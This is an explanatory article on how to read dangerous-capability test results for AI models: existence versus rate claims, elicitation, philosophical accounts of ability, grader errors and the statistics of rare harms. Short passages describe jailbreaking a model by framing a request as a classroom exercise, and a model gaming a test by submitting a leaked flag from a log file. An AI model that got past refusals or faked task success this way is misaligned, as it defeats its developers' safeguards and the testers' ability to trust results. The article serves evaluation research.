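# Existence Claims and Rate Claims in AI Dangerous-Capability Thresholds

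## Runs, successes and thresholds in dangerous-capability tests

In a dangerous-capability test, researchers give an AI model a task that stands in for a step towards serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the production of a pathogen, and record whether the model completes it. Companies that build the most advanced models and some government institutes run these tests. The results inform decisions about safeguards and release, and sometimes about whether to continue developing the model.

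A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeated testing therefore produces a count of successes, but safety rules mostly describe what a model can or cannot do. Deciding from the count whether a model can do the task is harder than it looks.

### Why the same model gives different results

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, describes the steps. The model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A component called the decoder then picks the next token, often by drawing at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text,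 and the cycle repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token passage can come out in roughly 10^94 ways, though most have a negligible probability.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0, the decoder always chooses the most probable token. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, for models that write code, that a higher temperature flattens the distribution and makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen, so two answers to the same prompt may differ in a variable's name or in the whole approach to the problem.

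The differences grow when the model works as an agent, that is, inside a program that lets it issue commands, read the results and act again. One different token can change a search query, which changes the results that all later steps build on. Hydari and Iqbal add that runs can also differ for reasons other than the random draw, such as a web page changing between runs or the company's servers processing the request in a different batch. A tester can fix the random numbers in advance, but that does not stop a web page from changing.

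*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents' scores vary between identical runs, using a standard set of 500 harmless software-repair tasks. The researchers ran each combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in total. The share of tasks an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between repeats. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where one agent's ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. They attribute this to rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers distribute work. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens.

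The size of these swings is specific to those models and tasks, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for a test of cyberattacks, though the same mechanism applies. If anything, the figures understate the variation, because averaging over 500 tasks smooths out most of it. A dangerous-capability test may have only a handful of tasks or just one, and a run on a single task either succeeds or fails.

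### The parts of a test

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) give a simple example from computer security. The model receives a program with a security flaw. Exploiting the flaw gives it access to a hidden piece of text, which it submits to complete the task. Security competitions use the same format, called "capture the flag".

Any such test has a task (here, to find and exploit the flaw) and a success criterion (the submitted text matches the hidden one). The testers choose which tools the model has (such as a command line or internet access), how much time or how many tokens it can use, and how many runs to make. A run, or attempt, is one complete try at the task, and it ends in success or failure.

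Each choice affects how a success should be interpreted. If the flaw appeared in the model's training text, the model may reproduce a known solution from memory, in which case the test no longer measures the ability to discover flaws. Internet access raises the same concern, since the model can look the flaw up. But real attackers have internet access, so Gekker and colleagues point out that a test without it may no longer resemble the danger that prompted the test. The time limit also matters, because a run that would have succeeded in its third hour counts as a failure under a two-hour limit.

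Some tests have success criteria that are less clear-cut than matching a piece of text, and some have a person working with the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, describes a more elaborate test. Novices carry out a simulated version of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. An attempt here is a person's attempt with the model's help, and the testers measure the difference between the two groups' success rates.

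A failed run is harder to interpret than a successful one. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it clumsy instructions, poor tools or too little time. It may also have refused because its developer trained it to decline such requests. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through better prompts and tools, additional training and more computing time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, surveyed the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Seven of the companies stated an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

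Even conscientious testers may achieve less than an outsider would. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) concedes that a malicious actor may put in far more effort than the company's own testers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further, stating that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

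Elicitation also separates capability from propensity. A model's capability is what it achieves when testers push for its best performance, and its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. *PropensityBench* (2025) distinguishes what models "can" do from what they "would" do with dangerous tools, and reports that the two are largely independent, with more capable models behaving no more safely under pressure. Risk depends on both, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues. The two are easy to confuse when results are given as percentages. Suppose a model copies itself to another computer in 30% of runs. That figure measures capability if the testers told the model to do so and helped it, but propensity if the model did so unprompted, which most people would find more alarming.

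### Capability thresholds and red lines

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers write most of these thresholds themselves. According to METR, nine of the twelve companies had capability thresholds in their policies by December 2025. When a model approaches or crosses a threshold, companies usually protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely against theft and restrict what users can do with the model. Nine companies also set conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development. OpenAI, for example, distinguished a High level, which requires safeguards before release, from a Critical level, which requires them during development.

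Law has begun to use thresholds too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Under both texts, companies still set the thresholds themselves.

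Developers usually describe a threshold in words, which someone must then translate into a test result. According to Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind defines the level of capability at which misuse could occur, then maps it to a concrete score on a suite of tasks. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be convenient to measure, closely tied to the danger in question and easy to resolve, so that experts agree on whether the model has exceeded it. They insist that the parties settle its meaning at the design stage, since a dispute after the results are in does far more damage. Their own example shows how hard this is. They suggest a threshold of malicious code that moves through a network "undetected with high probability" by standard security software, which calls for a rate but doesn't specify the figure.

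A red line is a limit on AI capability or conduct that the parties agree must not be crossed. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that civil-society groups launched at the United Nations in September 2025, describes red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Some red lines, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system, restrict how people use AI, whatever the system's abilities. Others restrict the systems themselves. For example, if systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation are banned, only testing can show whether the ban covers a particular model.

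A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold also acquires new duties and may continue once it has met them, whereas crossing a red line violates a prohibition. Supporters of red lines also want proof of compliance before deployment. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, would have developers demonstrate in advance that their systems will stay within the line. It argues that the definition must therefore be precise enough to test, with a clearly acceptable region, a clearly unacceptable one, and as small a grey area as possible between them. However, one researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observed that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it drifts from the abstract risk that originally worried people.

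It has not been settled who would set such lines internationally. The Global Call for AI Red Lines envisages a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems and penalise violations, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance. It asked governments for an agreement by the end of 2026. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed lines that September. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres gave states another year to develop a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, according to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026).

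Evaluators will need a rule for turning results into a verdict. A breach is a finding, by a stated rule of evidence, that a red line was crossed. The crossing itself is a fact about the model or its developer, but evaluators who apply different rules of evidence to the same runs can disagree about whether there was a breach.

### Three successes in ten runs

In an invented example, a laboratory tests whether a model can take control of a server in a simulated company network. The model has a command line and no internet access, and each run ends after two million tokens. A run counts as a success if the model submits a piece of text that the testers hid on the server. The laboratory makes ten runs, and the model succeeds in three.

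The existence claim is that the model can produce the result at least once under the stated conditions. The rate claim is that each run under those conditions has a probability *p* of producing the result, where *p* is called the success rate.

The experiment supports the existence claim that the model can do the task. One success would have been enough, provided the testers had checked that it was genuine and that the hidden text had not leaked into the model's instructions. The seven failures do not weaken this claim.

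For the rate claim, the testers divide the number of successes, *c*, by the number of runs, *n*, and estimate a success rate of 3/10, or 30%. "The model does it most of the time" would require a success rate above 50%, so the result does not support that claim. It doesn't quite refute it either, because a model with a true success rate, *p*, of 50% would still produce three or fewer successes in ten runs about 17% of the time.

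Suppose a red line says, "A model must not be capable of taking control of a server without human help." Two judges could accept every number in the laboratory's report and still disagree about whether the model has crossed this line. One takes "capable" to mean "able to do it at least once" and finds a breach. The other takes the word as people often use it of a surgeon or a pilot, whom nobody calls capable for three good outcomes in ten, and finds no breach.

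The Global Call for AI Red Lines uses similar wording. One of its example red lines would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation, but it does not specify a number of runs or a share of successes. The campaign leaves exact definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Unless they add the missing terms, a judge cannot tell from the word "capable" alone whether to test the existence claim or the rate claim.

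## What it means to say that a model can do something

Like "capable", the word "can" leaves open what a test would have to show. The sentence "The model can take control of a server" has at least four readings:

- *Bare possibility*: the probability that the model takes control of the server is above zero.
- *Observed success*: the model has taken control of the server at least once.
- *Reliability*: under some conditions, the model takes control of the server reliably.
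- *Success when trying*: under some conditions, the model would reliably take control of the server if it tried.

The laboratory's three successes in ten runs establish bare possibility and observed success. They establish reliability only if three in ten is often enough.

### A program that writes at random

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM. Like a language model, it takes in text and returns text. But it ignores its input and picks every token at random, with each token in the vocabulary equally likely. UNIFORM could produce any text that a language model could, including working attack code.

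If "can" means bare possibility, UNIFORM can therefore do anything that a language model can do in writing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 20-token text is about one in 10^94, which is above zero. A red line based on this reading would ban a random-number generator. It would also ban nearly every language model, because the formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Unless the decoder discards the least likely tokens, every model "can" write every text that fits within its length limit. A test that counts a task as solved if any one of an enormous number of runs succeeds has much the same problem.

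Observed success is a much better test, since UNIFORM would practically never pass it. A billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would have given it less than one chance in 10^67 of producing that 20-token text. Success is still possible, though, and Harding and Sharadin ask readers to imagine UNIFORM having a "shocking run of luck." On the observed-success reading, it would then count as having an ability that it plainly lacks, since its next output would be gibberish again.

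Luck of this kind is a minor concern in a short test. A model that succeeds once in a million runs has only about a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. A genuine success in ten runs is therefore good evidence that the model's success rate is far above one in a million, which is a large part of why a single success impresses people.

UNIFORM can do almost nothing on the reliability reading, which seems right. Better instructions don't help, because its output does not depend on them. But if testers fix the random numbers in advance, UNIFORM returns the same text every time, and some choice of numbers might happen to give the right answer to a single task. To rule this out, reliability has to mean success across different random draws, and preferably across different versions of the task.

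### What separates an ability from luck

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for any account of what models can do. They illustrate these with the example of Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

Under the reliability requirement, the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability, other things being equal. If Kevin judges one vase correctly, he may have guessed, so a sensible examiner shows him many.

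The second requirement is to keep competence apart from performance, a distinction Harding and Sharadin take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what someone does on a given occasion. Kevin may misjudge a vase in poor light without losing his expertise. Likewise, models do better when the prompt includes worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts known as jailbreaks get a model to answer requests it normally refuses. In one study they cite, splitting text into tokens differently significantly improved scores on a set of abstract puzzles. Harding and Sharadin argue that in all these cases the testers changed the method of elicitation but not the model's ability.

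They call the remaining requirement non-coincidence. If Kevin sorts the vases correctly only because he has memorised their labels, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition, he is not detecting forgeries. Similarly, a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would give the right answer when asked for the sum of 23 and 34, but without adding the numbers.

This also happens in real tests. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), it did so partly through shortcuts. For example, BERT tended to treat a sentence as following from another if all its words appeared in the other. This rule fails for "The guard saw the thief" and "The thief saw the guard". BERT did worse when researchers built examples on which such shortcuts give the wrong answer.

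The reliability reading corresponds to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, which they believe most people in machine learning use. On this analysis, a model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across different versions of the task. Background conditions include the prompt, the temperature and the surrounding software. Poor results under one set of conditions do not rule out the ability, because the model may do well under another, so the analysis distinguishes competence from performance. But it also counts coincidental success as ability. A program that merely copied its prompt would reliably output attack code whenever the prompt contained some, so it would qualify as able to write attack code.

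Under the proposed conditional analysis of model abilities, a model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. Saying that the model "tries" is shorthand for this condition on its output and doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

One proposed test of whether a model is trying to do a task is to change the input. The output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. For example, a model that is really adding should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". Testers run many versions of the task under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail this check, and measure how reliably the model succeeds in the rest.

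UNIFORM fails the check because its output changes at random even when the task stays the same. It therefore never counts as trying, so none of its outputs can be used to judge its ability. Strictly speaking, "whenever it tries, it succeeds" is still true of UNIFORM, but only because there are no cases in which it tries. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by advising caution about ability claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

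The conditional analysis is most useful for models that refuse. Suppose testers make 100 requests for attack code, and the model refuses 90 and succeeds in 9 of the remaining 10. Its overall success rate is 9%, but its success rate when it tries is 90%. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries and leaves its success rate when trying unchanged. If so, a user who found a way past the refusals would get working attack code nine times in ten.

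They acknowledge that the check has limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. Behaviour alone may also not show which explanation of an output is best, so researchers may need to examine the model's internal workings.

### Darts players and other people

In 1976 the philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. Kenny denied that this player has the ability to hit the bull. He argued that if one success were enough, we could no longer use the word "ability" to distinguish skill from luck, and that people ask about abilities in order to make that distinction.

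Jaster (2020) argues in *Agents' Abilities* that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. The proportion required depends on the context. A darts player who hits the bullseye once in 100 throws does not usually count as able to hit it, although in some contexts she may.

Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from a person's track record, which is the share of the person's actual attempts that succeeded. The track record is evidence of the modal success rate but does not define it. AI testers rely on much the same distinction when they treat the observed share of successes, *c*/*n*, as an estimate of the success rate, *p*. The modal success rate covers only situations in which the person intends to act, much as Harding and Sharadin keep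 only the outputs in which the model tries.

Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan proposed a different account of "can" in 2017. As Mandelkern (2023) summarises it in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, a person can do something if some action is practically available to her and she would do the thing if she tried that action. His example is Mirabel, an excellent darts player who unknowingly sees left and right reversed. If she tries to hit the left side of the board, she hits the right. Yet there is a good sense in which she can hit the left side, because she only has to aim for the right.

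A model may refuse a direct request for attack code but write the same code when the user jailbreaks it by presenting the request as a classroom exercise. A tester who made only the direct request would wrongly conclude that the model can't write the code.

Harding and Sharadin consider using this account for a difficult case of their own, in which refusal training works perfectly and no prompt could ever get the model to try. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. The 2017 account gives the same answer, provided that no available action leads to the harmful result. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to perform it, so the account again depends on a probability.

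### The case against requiring reliability

Mandelkern now thinks that a success shows ability even if it was a fluke. Susie, a small child, hits the bullseye about once in every thousand throws, and she will throw at 3 pm. Mandelkern puts the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye then at 0.1%. If ability required control, or a good chance of success, that chance would have to be zero, because we already know that Susie has neither.

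Someone might object that 0.1% is the chance that she *will* hit the bullseye, and that people confuse this with the chance that she *can*. Mandelkern therefore supposes that there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all. The chance that she will hit the bullseye drops to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1%. He concludes that control is not part of the meaning of "can", and that "success does entail ability".

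Mandelkern's argument is good, but it rests on his own intuitions and some informal polling, and it concerns a single throw. He distinguishes "Susie can hit the bullseye at 3 pm" from "Susie can hit bullseyes". One lucky hit does not establish the general statement, and he allows that general abilities may involve control after all. Capability thresholds and red lines are general statements about what a model can do across its use, and Harding and Sharadin also say they are writing about general capabilities. So if a model takes control of a server on one run, Mandelkern's argument supports saying that it was able to do so on that run, but doesn't show that it can take control of servers in general.

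For dangerous capabilities, there is a stronger argument against requiring reliability than the grammar of "can". Some results are so harmful that one would be too many. Harding and Sharadin concede in a footnote that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, there may be cause for concern if the model does such a thing in *any* situation, so the required degree of reliability depends on the capability.

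This concession matters more for red lines than for most of the abilities they discuss, since red lines concern the gravest harms. But it can't mean literally any situation, because UNIFORM also produces hate speech in some situation. The concession lowers the required rate, perhaps to a very small number, but the rate must stay above zero.

### The rate inside "can"

The reliability reading has two layers. It requires that there be at least one set of conditions under which the model does well enough, and "well enough" is a rate over runs. In symbols, let *B* be a set of conditions, *p*(*B*) the model's success rate under those conditions, and *r* the lowest rate that counts as reliable. Then the model can do the task if

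max *p*(*B*) ≥ *r*,

where the maximum covers all the sets of conditions that the testers allow. The outer layer is an existence claim about elicitation, and the inner layer is a rate claim about runs.

In an invented test, a laboratory tries three set-ups, with 20 runs each:

| Set-up | Successes in 20 runs | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0 | 0% |
| Better tools and instructions | 2 | 10% |
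| Additional training on similar tasks | 14 | 70% |

If the estimates are accurate, then at a required rate of 50% the model can do the task if the allowed conditions include additional training, but not otherwise. At a required rate of 5%, better tools and instructions are enough.

The choice of set-ups is partly a convention. Harding and Sharadin regard a model given additional training as a new model, but they accept that success after a little training is indirect evidence about the original one. They suggest that the amount of computing this training takes could measure how hard an ability is to elicit. They also say that a model behind a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful output before it reaches the user, keeps its general ability but lacks the ability as deployed. A red line therefore has to specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with its filters,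 which matters a great deal if someone steals the weights.

Even a rule that mentions no rate usually has one built in. Suppose a laboratory promises to report a breach if any of ten runs succeeds. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, where *p* is the model's success rate. A model with a success rate of 30% would trigger the rule 97% of the time, but one with a success rate of 1% would trigger it only about 10% of the time, so by choosing ten runs the laboratory has accepted that it will usually miss the second model. Only a rule based on bare possibility involves no rate, and UNIFORM shows why nobody could use such a rule.

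### Why one success proves more than many failures

A single valid success proves an existence claim. No number of failures can disprove it, because the next run might succeed. A model with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing 100 runs in a row. Even if a model's success rate were zero under the tested conditions, a better prompt or better tools might raise it.

Researchers widely accept that failures are weak evidence against an ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), which cites Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability, makes this point about competence in general. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists reasons why a model may fail at something within its competence, including limits on computation and task demands unrelated to the ability. For example, a child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because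 the wording of the question confuses her. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the child to a model that cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the competence.

There is less agreement about successes. *Agentic Large Language Models* maintains that passing a single test does not establish a capacity either. This is compatible with the claim that one success is proof. One success proves that the model produced the result, but not that it has a general competence that would produce the result again on a different server with a different flaw. One success may therefore be enough evidence for a red line that prohibits the result, but a red line that prohibits the competence requires more.

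Failures are evidence against a rate claim. A hundred failures in a row practically rule out a success rate of 50%, although a rate of 1% remains plausible. Failures can also refute an existence claim about a finished set of runs, such as "the model succeeded in at least one of these 100". But that claim only describes the test, and people who ask whether a model can attack a network want to know about future runs. Because testing can prove that a model is able to do something but not that it is unable to, much depends on whether the developer has to show that its model is safe or the regulator has to show that it is dangerous.

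### When a success is not a success

The proof depends on the word "valid". Many tests use an automatic grader, a program or another model that decides whether a run succeeded, and graders make mistakes. Suppose that a model cannot do the task at all and that the grader wrongly passes 1% of failed runs. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the grader correctly fails all of 100 runs is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In the other 63% of such tests, the grader records at least one success for a model that cannot do the task.

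The problem grows with the number of runs, as the following table shows for a model that never succeeds:

| Failed runs that the grader wrongly passes | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | practically 100% |

*Chance of at least one false success.*

Testers need many runs to find a rare ability, but each run also gives the grader another chance to pass a failure by mistake. If the grader wrongly passes 1% of failures, a model that can't do the task will pass about as often as a model that succeeds in 1% of runs and is graded perfectly. To keep the chance of any false pass in 100 runs below 5%, the grader must wrongly pass no more than about one failure in 2,000.

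If a grader occasionally passes a failed run, the effect on a rate claim is small. When a model succeeds in 30% of runs and the grader wrongly passes 1% of the failed runs, the measured rate averages 30.7%, a difference too small to change most decisions. An existence claim, however, can depend entirely on one run, so someone has to check that the run really succeeded.

When successes are rare, there are few to check again. If a second check also wrongly passes 1% of the false successes, and its mistakes are independent of the first grader's, the chance of any false success surviving in 100 runs falls from 63% to about 1%. The reduction may be smaller if both graders rely on the same faulty sign of success, because they may then be wrong about the same run.

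Memorised answers are harder to judge because the output is correct. Harding and Sharadin cite research showing that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect. The usual remedy is to test with new questions, but whether a memorised answer should count depends on what the threshold is about. A memorised answer is not evidence that a model can discover security flaws, but if the threshold concerns giving a novice working instructions for a weapon, memorised instructions are as dangerous as any others. Harding and Sharadin similarly allow that an auctioneer who shows Kevin only vases he has memorised can rely on his verdicts, even though Kevin has no general ability to detect forgeries.

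A model can also cheat by satisfying the success criterion without doing the task. In the laboratory's server test, the testers might have left a copy of the hidden text in a log file that the model can read. The model could then submit the text without taking control of the server. Unlike random grading errors, this sort of mistake tends to repeat. If the model finds the file in 30 of 100 runs, the false successes look like a real success rate of 30%, and both the existence claim and the rate claim are wrong. Harding and Sharadin's advice to change the task applies here too. The testers can put a new text on the server and leave the old one in the log. A model that has taken control of the server will be able to submit the new text.

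## What it means to say that a model succeeds at a given rate

The laboratory's success rate of 30% means that the model succeeded in three of its ten runs against one server. Every rate needs a denominator, and "the model succeeds 30% of the time" could also refer to 30% of the tasks in a suite, of the prompts in a collection or of everything that users do with the model. The same model can have very different rates on these measures.

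### What the rate is a share of

Repeated runs of one task measure how dependably the model does that task, but they are weak evidence about other tasks.

Testers who want a more general result average over a suite of tasks, but the average may differ from the success rate on every task in the suite. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that faces one task 75% of the time and succeeds at it in 20% of attempts. The rest of the time it faces another task and succeeds in 80% of attempts. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%.

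Suppose the same proportions hold in a large population of tasks, and testers draw *M* tasks from it and make *N* runs on each. The variance of their estimated average is

(τ² + *v*/*N*) / *M*,

where τ² measures how much success rates differ between tasks and *v* measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. In this example τ² is 0.0675 and *v* is 0.16. With a budget of 100 runs, ten runs on each of ten tasks give a typical error of about 9 percentage points, whereas one run on each of 100 tasks gives about 5.

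When testers use a collection of prompts, they also have to decide whether to count prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figure for its model Claude 2, which gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If each of the four prompts drew between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.2% and 1.2%. Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant to a decision about release, because users receive responses.

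Some developers now measure success in actual use. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October 2026 the company's coding agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. For example, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

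The share of all uses that produce a harmful result can be a misleading measure of a model's capability. Suppose one request in a million asks for attack code, and the model supplies working code for nine in ten of those requests. Fewer than one use in a million then produces attack code, even though requests for it usually succeed. A more useful denominator is the number of attempts by people trying to produce the harmful result.

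Testers can only approximate those attempts. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

### A rate belongs to a model and its test conditions

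Changing the prompt, the tools or the token limit can change the success rate while the model stays the same. Kaur points out that scoring also affects the measured rate, because a stricter grader that flags borderline outputs will find a higher harm rate in the same model.

"The model's success rate" is therefore shorthand for *p*(*B*), its rate under a set of conditions *B*. A full statement of the laboratory's result would be that the model, with a command line, no internet access and two million tokens, took control of this server in 30% of runs. If another laboratory gets 60% with better tools, the difference is not evidence that the model has improved.

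### How precisely ten runs measure a rate

Even under fixed conditions, three successes in ten runs do not show that *p* is exactly 30%. The usual approach is to treat each run as the toss of a biased coin that comes up heads with probability *p*. The binomial formula then gives the probability of exactly *c* successes in *n* runs:

[*n*! / (*c*! (*n* − *c*)!)] × *p*^*c* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *c*).

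The first part of the formula is the number of orders in which the successes can occur. Three successes in ten runs can occur in 120 orders, and if *p* is 30%, the probability of exactly three successes is about 27%.

The Clopper-Pearson method uses this formula to find a range of plausible values for *p*, called a 95% confidence interval. For three successes in ten runs, the interval is about 7% to 65%. Its lower end is the value of *p* at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the value at which three or fewer would. If testers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true *p*.

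The laboratory's model might therefore succeed once in 15 attempts or nearly two times in three. More runs narrow the range:

| Runs | Interval if 30% of runs succeed | Interval if no run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% to 65% | 0% to 31% |
| 100 | 21% to 40% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 27% to 33% | 0% to 0.37% |

Ten failures in a row are thus compatible with a model that succeeds in almost a third of its runs.

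For zero successes, there is a shortcut called the rule of three. The chance that all *n* runs fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* at which this chance is still 5%, testers solve

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The upper limit is about 3% after a hundred runs without a success, and about 0.3% after a thousand.

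The rule is rough for ten runs, giving 30% when the exact answer is 26%. The limits in the table are somewhat higher because they come from a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% at its upper end and so changes the 3 in the rule to about 3.7.

### When runs are not independent

These calculations assume that *p* stays the same and that runs are independent, so that one run's result has no bearing on another's. Repeated runs of one task roughly meet these assumptions if each starts in a fresh copy of the environment with new random numbers. Runs are not independent if an agent can read notes from an earlier run, or if an overloaded computer cuts several runs short at once.

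Pooling results from different tasks causes a bigger problem. Suppose the laboratory makes ten runs on each of ten servers, and the model always takes control of three of them and never takes control of the other seven. It has 30 successes in 100 runs, for which the formula gives an interval of 21% to 40%. But every run on a given server had the same result, so the repeats added no evidence about servers in general. For that purpose, the experiment is equivalent to one run on each server, with three successes in ten, and the interval is 7% to 65%.

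The correlation is usually weaker than this. Statisticians often correct for it by dividing the number of runs or prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In an example from Kaur, prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones with a correlation of 0.1, which gives a divisor of 3.4. A collection of 520 such prompts contains about as much information as 153 independent ones.

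Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyse test results from METR and call the assumption of independence for these results "certainly wrong". One of their models lets the success rate vary around the value predicted from a task's difficulty, so the number of successes can vary more than the binomial formula allows.

### How far clean results can rule out rare harm

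In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Kaur asks how strongly a result with no harmful output should count in the model's favour. The paper defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which a single result, given a fixed testing budget, could shift the odds that the level of risk is unacceptable rather than acceptable.

For a clean result, the calculation compares a risky model, which produces harmful output at an unacceptable rate *p*, with a safer model that does so at half that rate. The chance that *n* independent prompts produce no harmful output is (1 − *p*)^*n* for the risky model and (1 − *p*/2)^*n* for the safer one. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the model is the risky one by

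[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, a clean result on AdvBench multiplies the odds by about 0.07. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, the multiplier is 0.77, so a clean result provides very little evidence.

As harms become rarer, the number of prompts needed rises in proportion. These are the figures from Kaur:

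| Unacceptable harm rate | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | Prompts needed to keep a risky model's chance of a clean result below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, enough to test for harms at a rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because the real rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. But if a harm is that rare, developers will need kinds of evidence other than a larger set of prompts.

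Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. The exact numbers depend on the comparison. If the comparison is with a model that never produces harmful output, roughly half as many prompts would cut the odds tenfold. Rarer harms would still need proportionally more prompts.

According to the paper, finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts is stronger evidence than finding one whenever the unacceptable rate is above about 1 in 750. When that rate is 1%, however, a single harmful output also favours the safer model, because the risky model would produce about five on average and the safer model two or three.

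The comparison is different for an existence claim, the claim that the model can produce the harmful output under at least one form of elicitation. Kaur finds that a test with no harmful outputs barely changes the odds that this claim is true, however many prompts the test covers. A harmful output that testers can reproduce, using a method with a false-positive rate of 1%, raises those odds a hundredfold.

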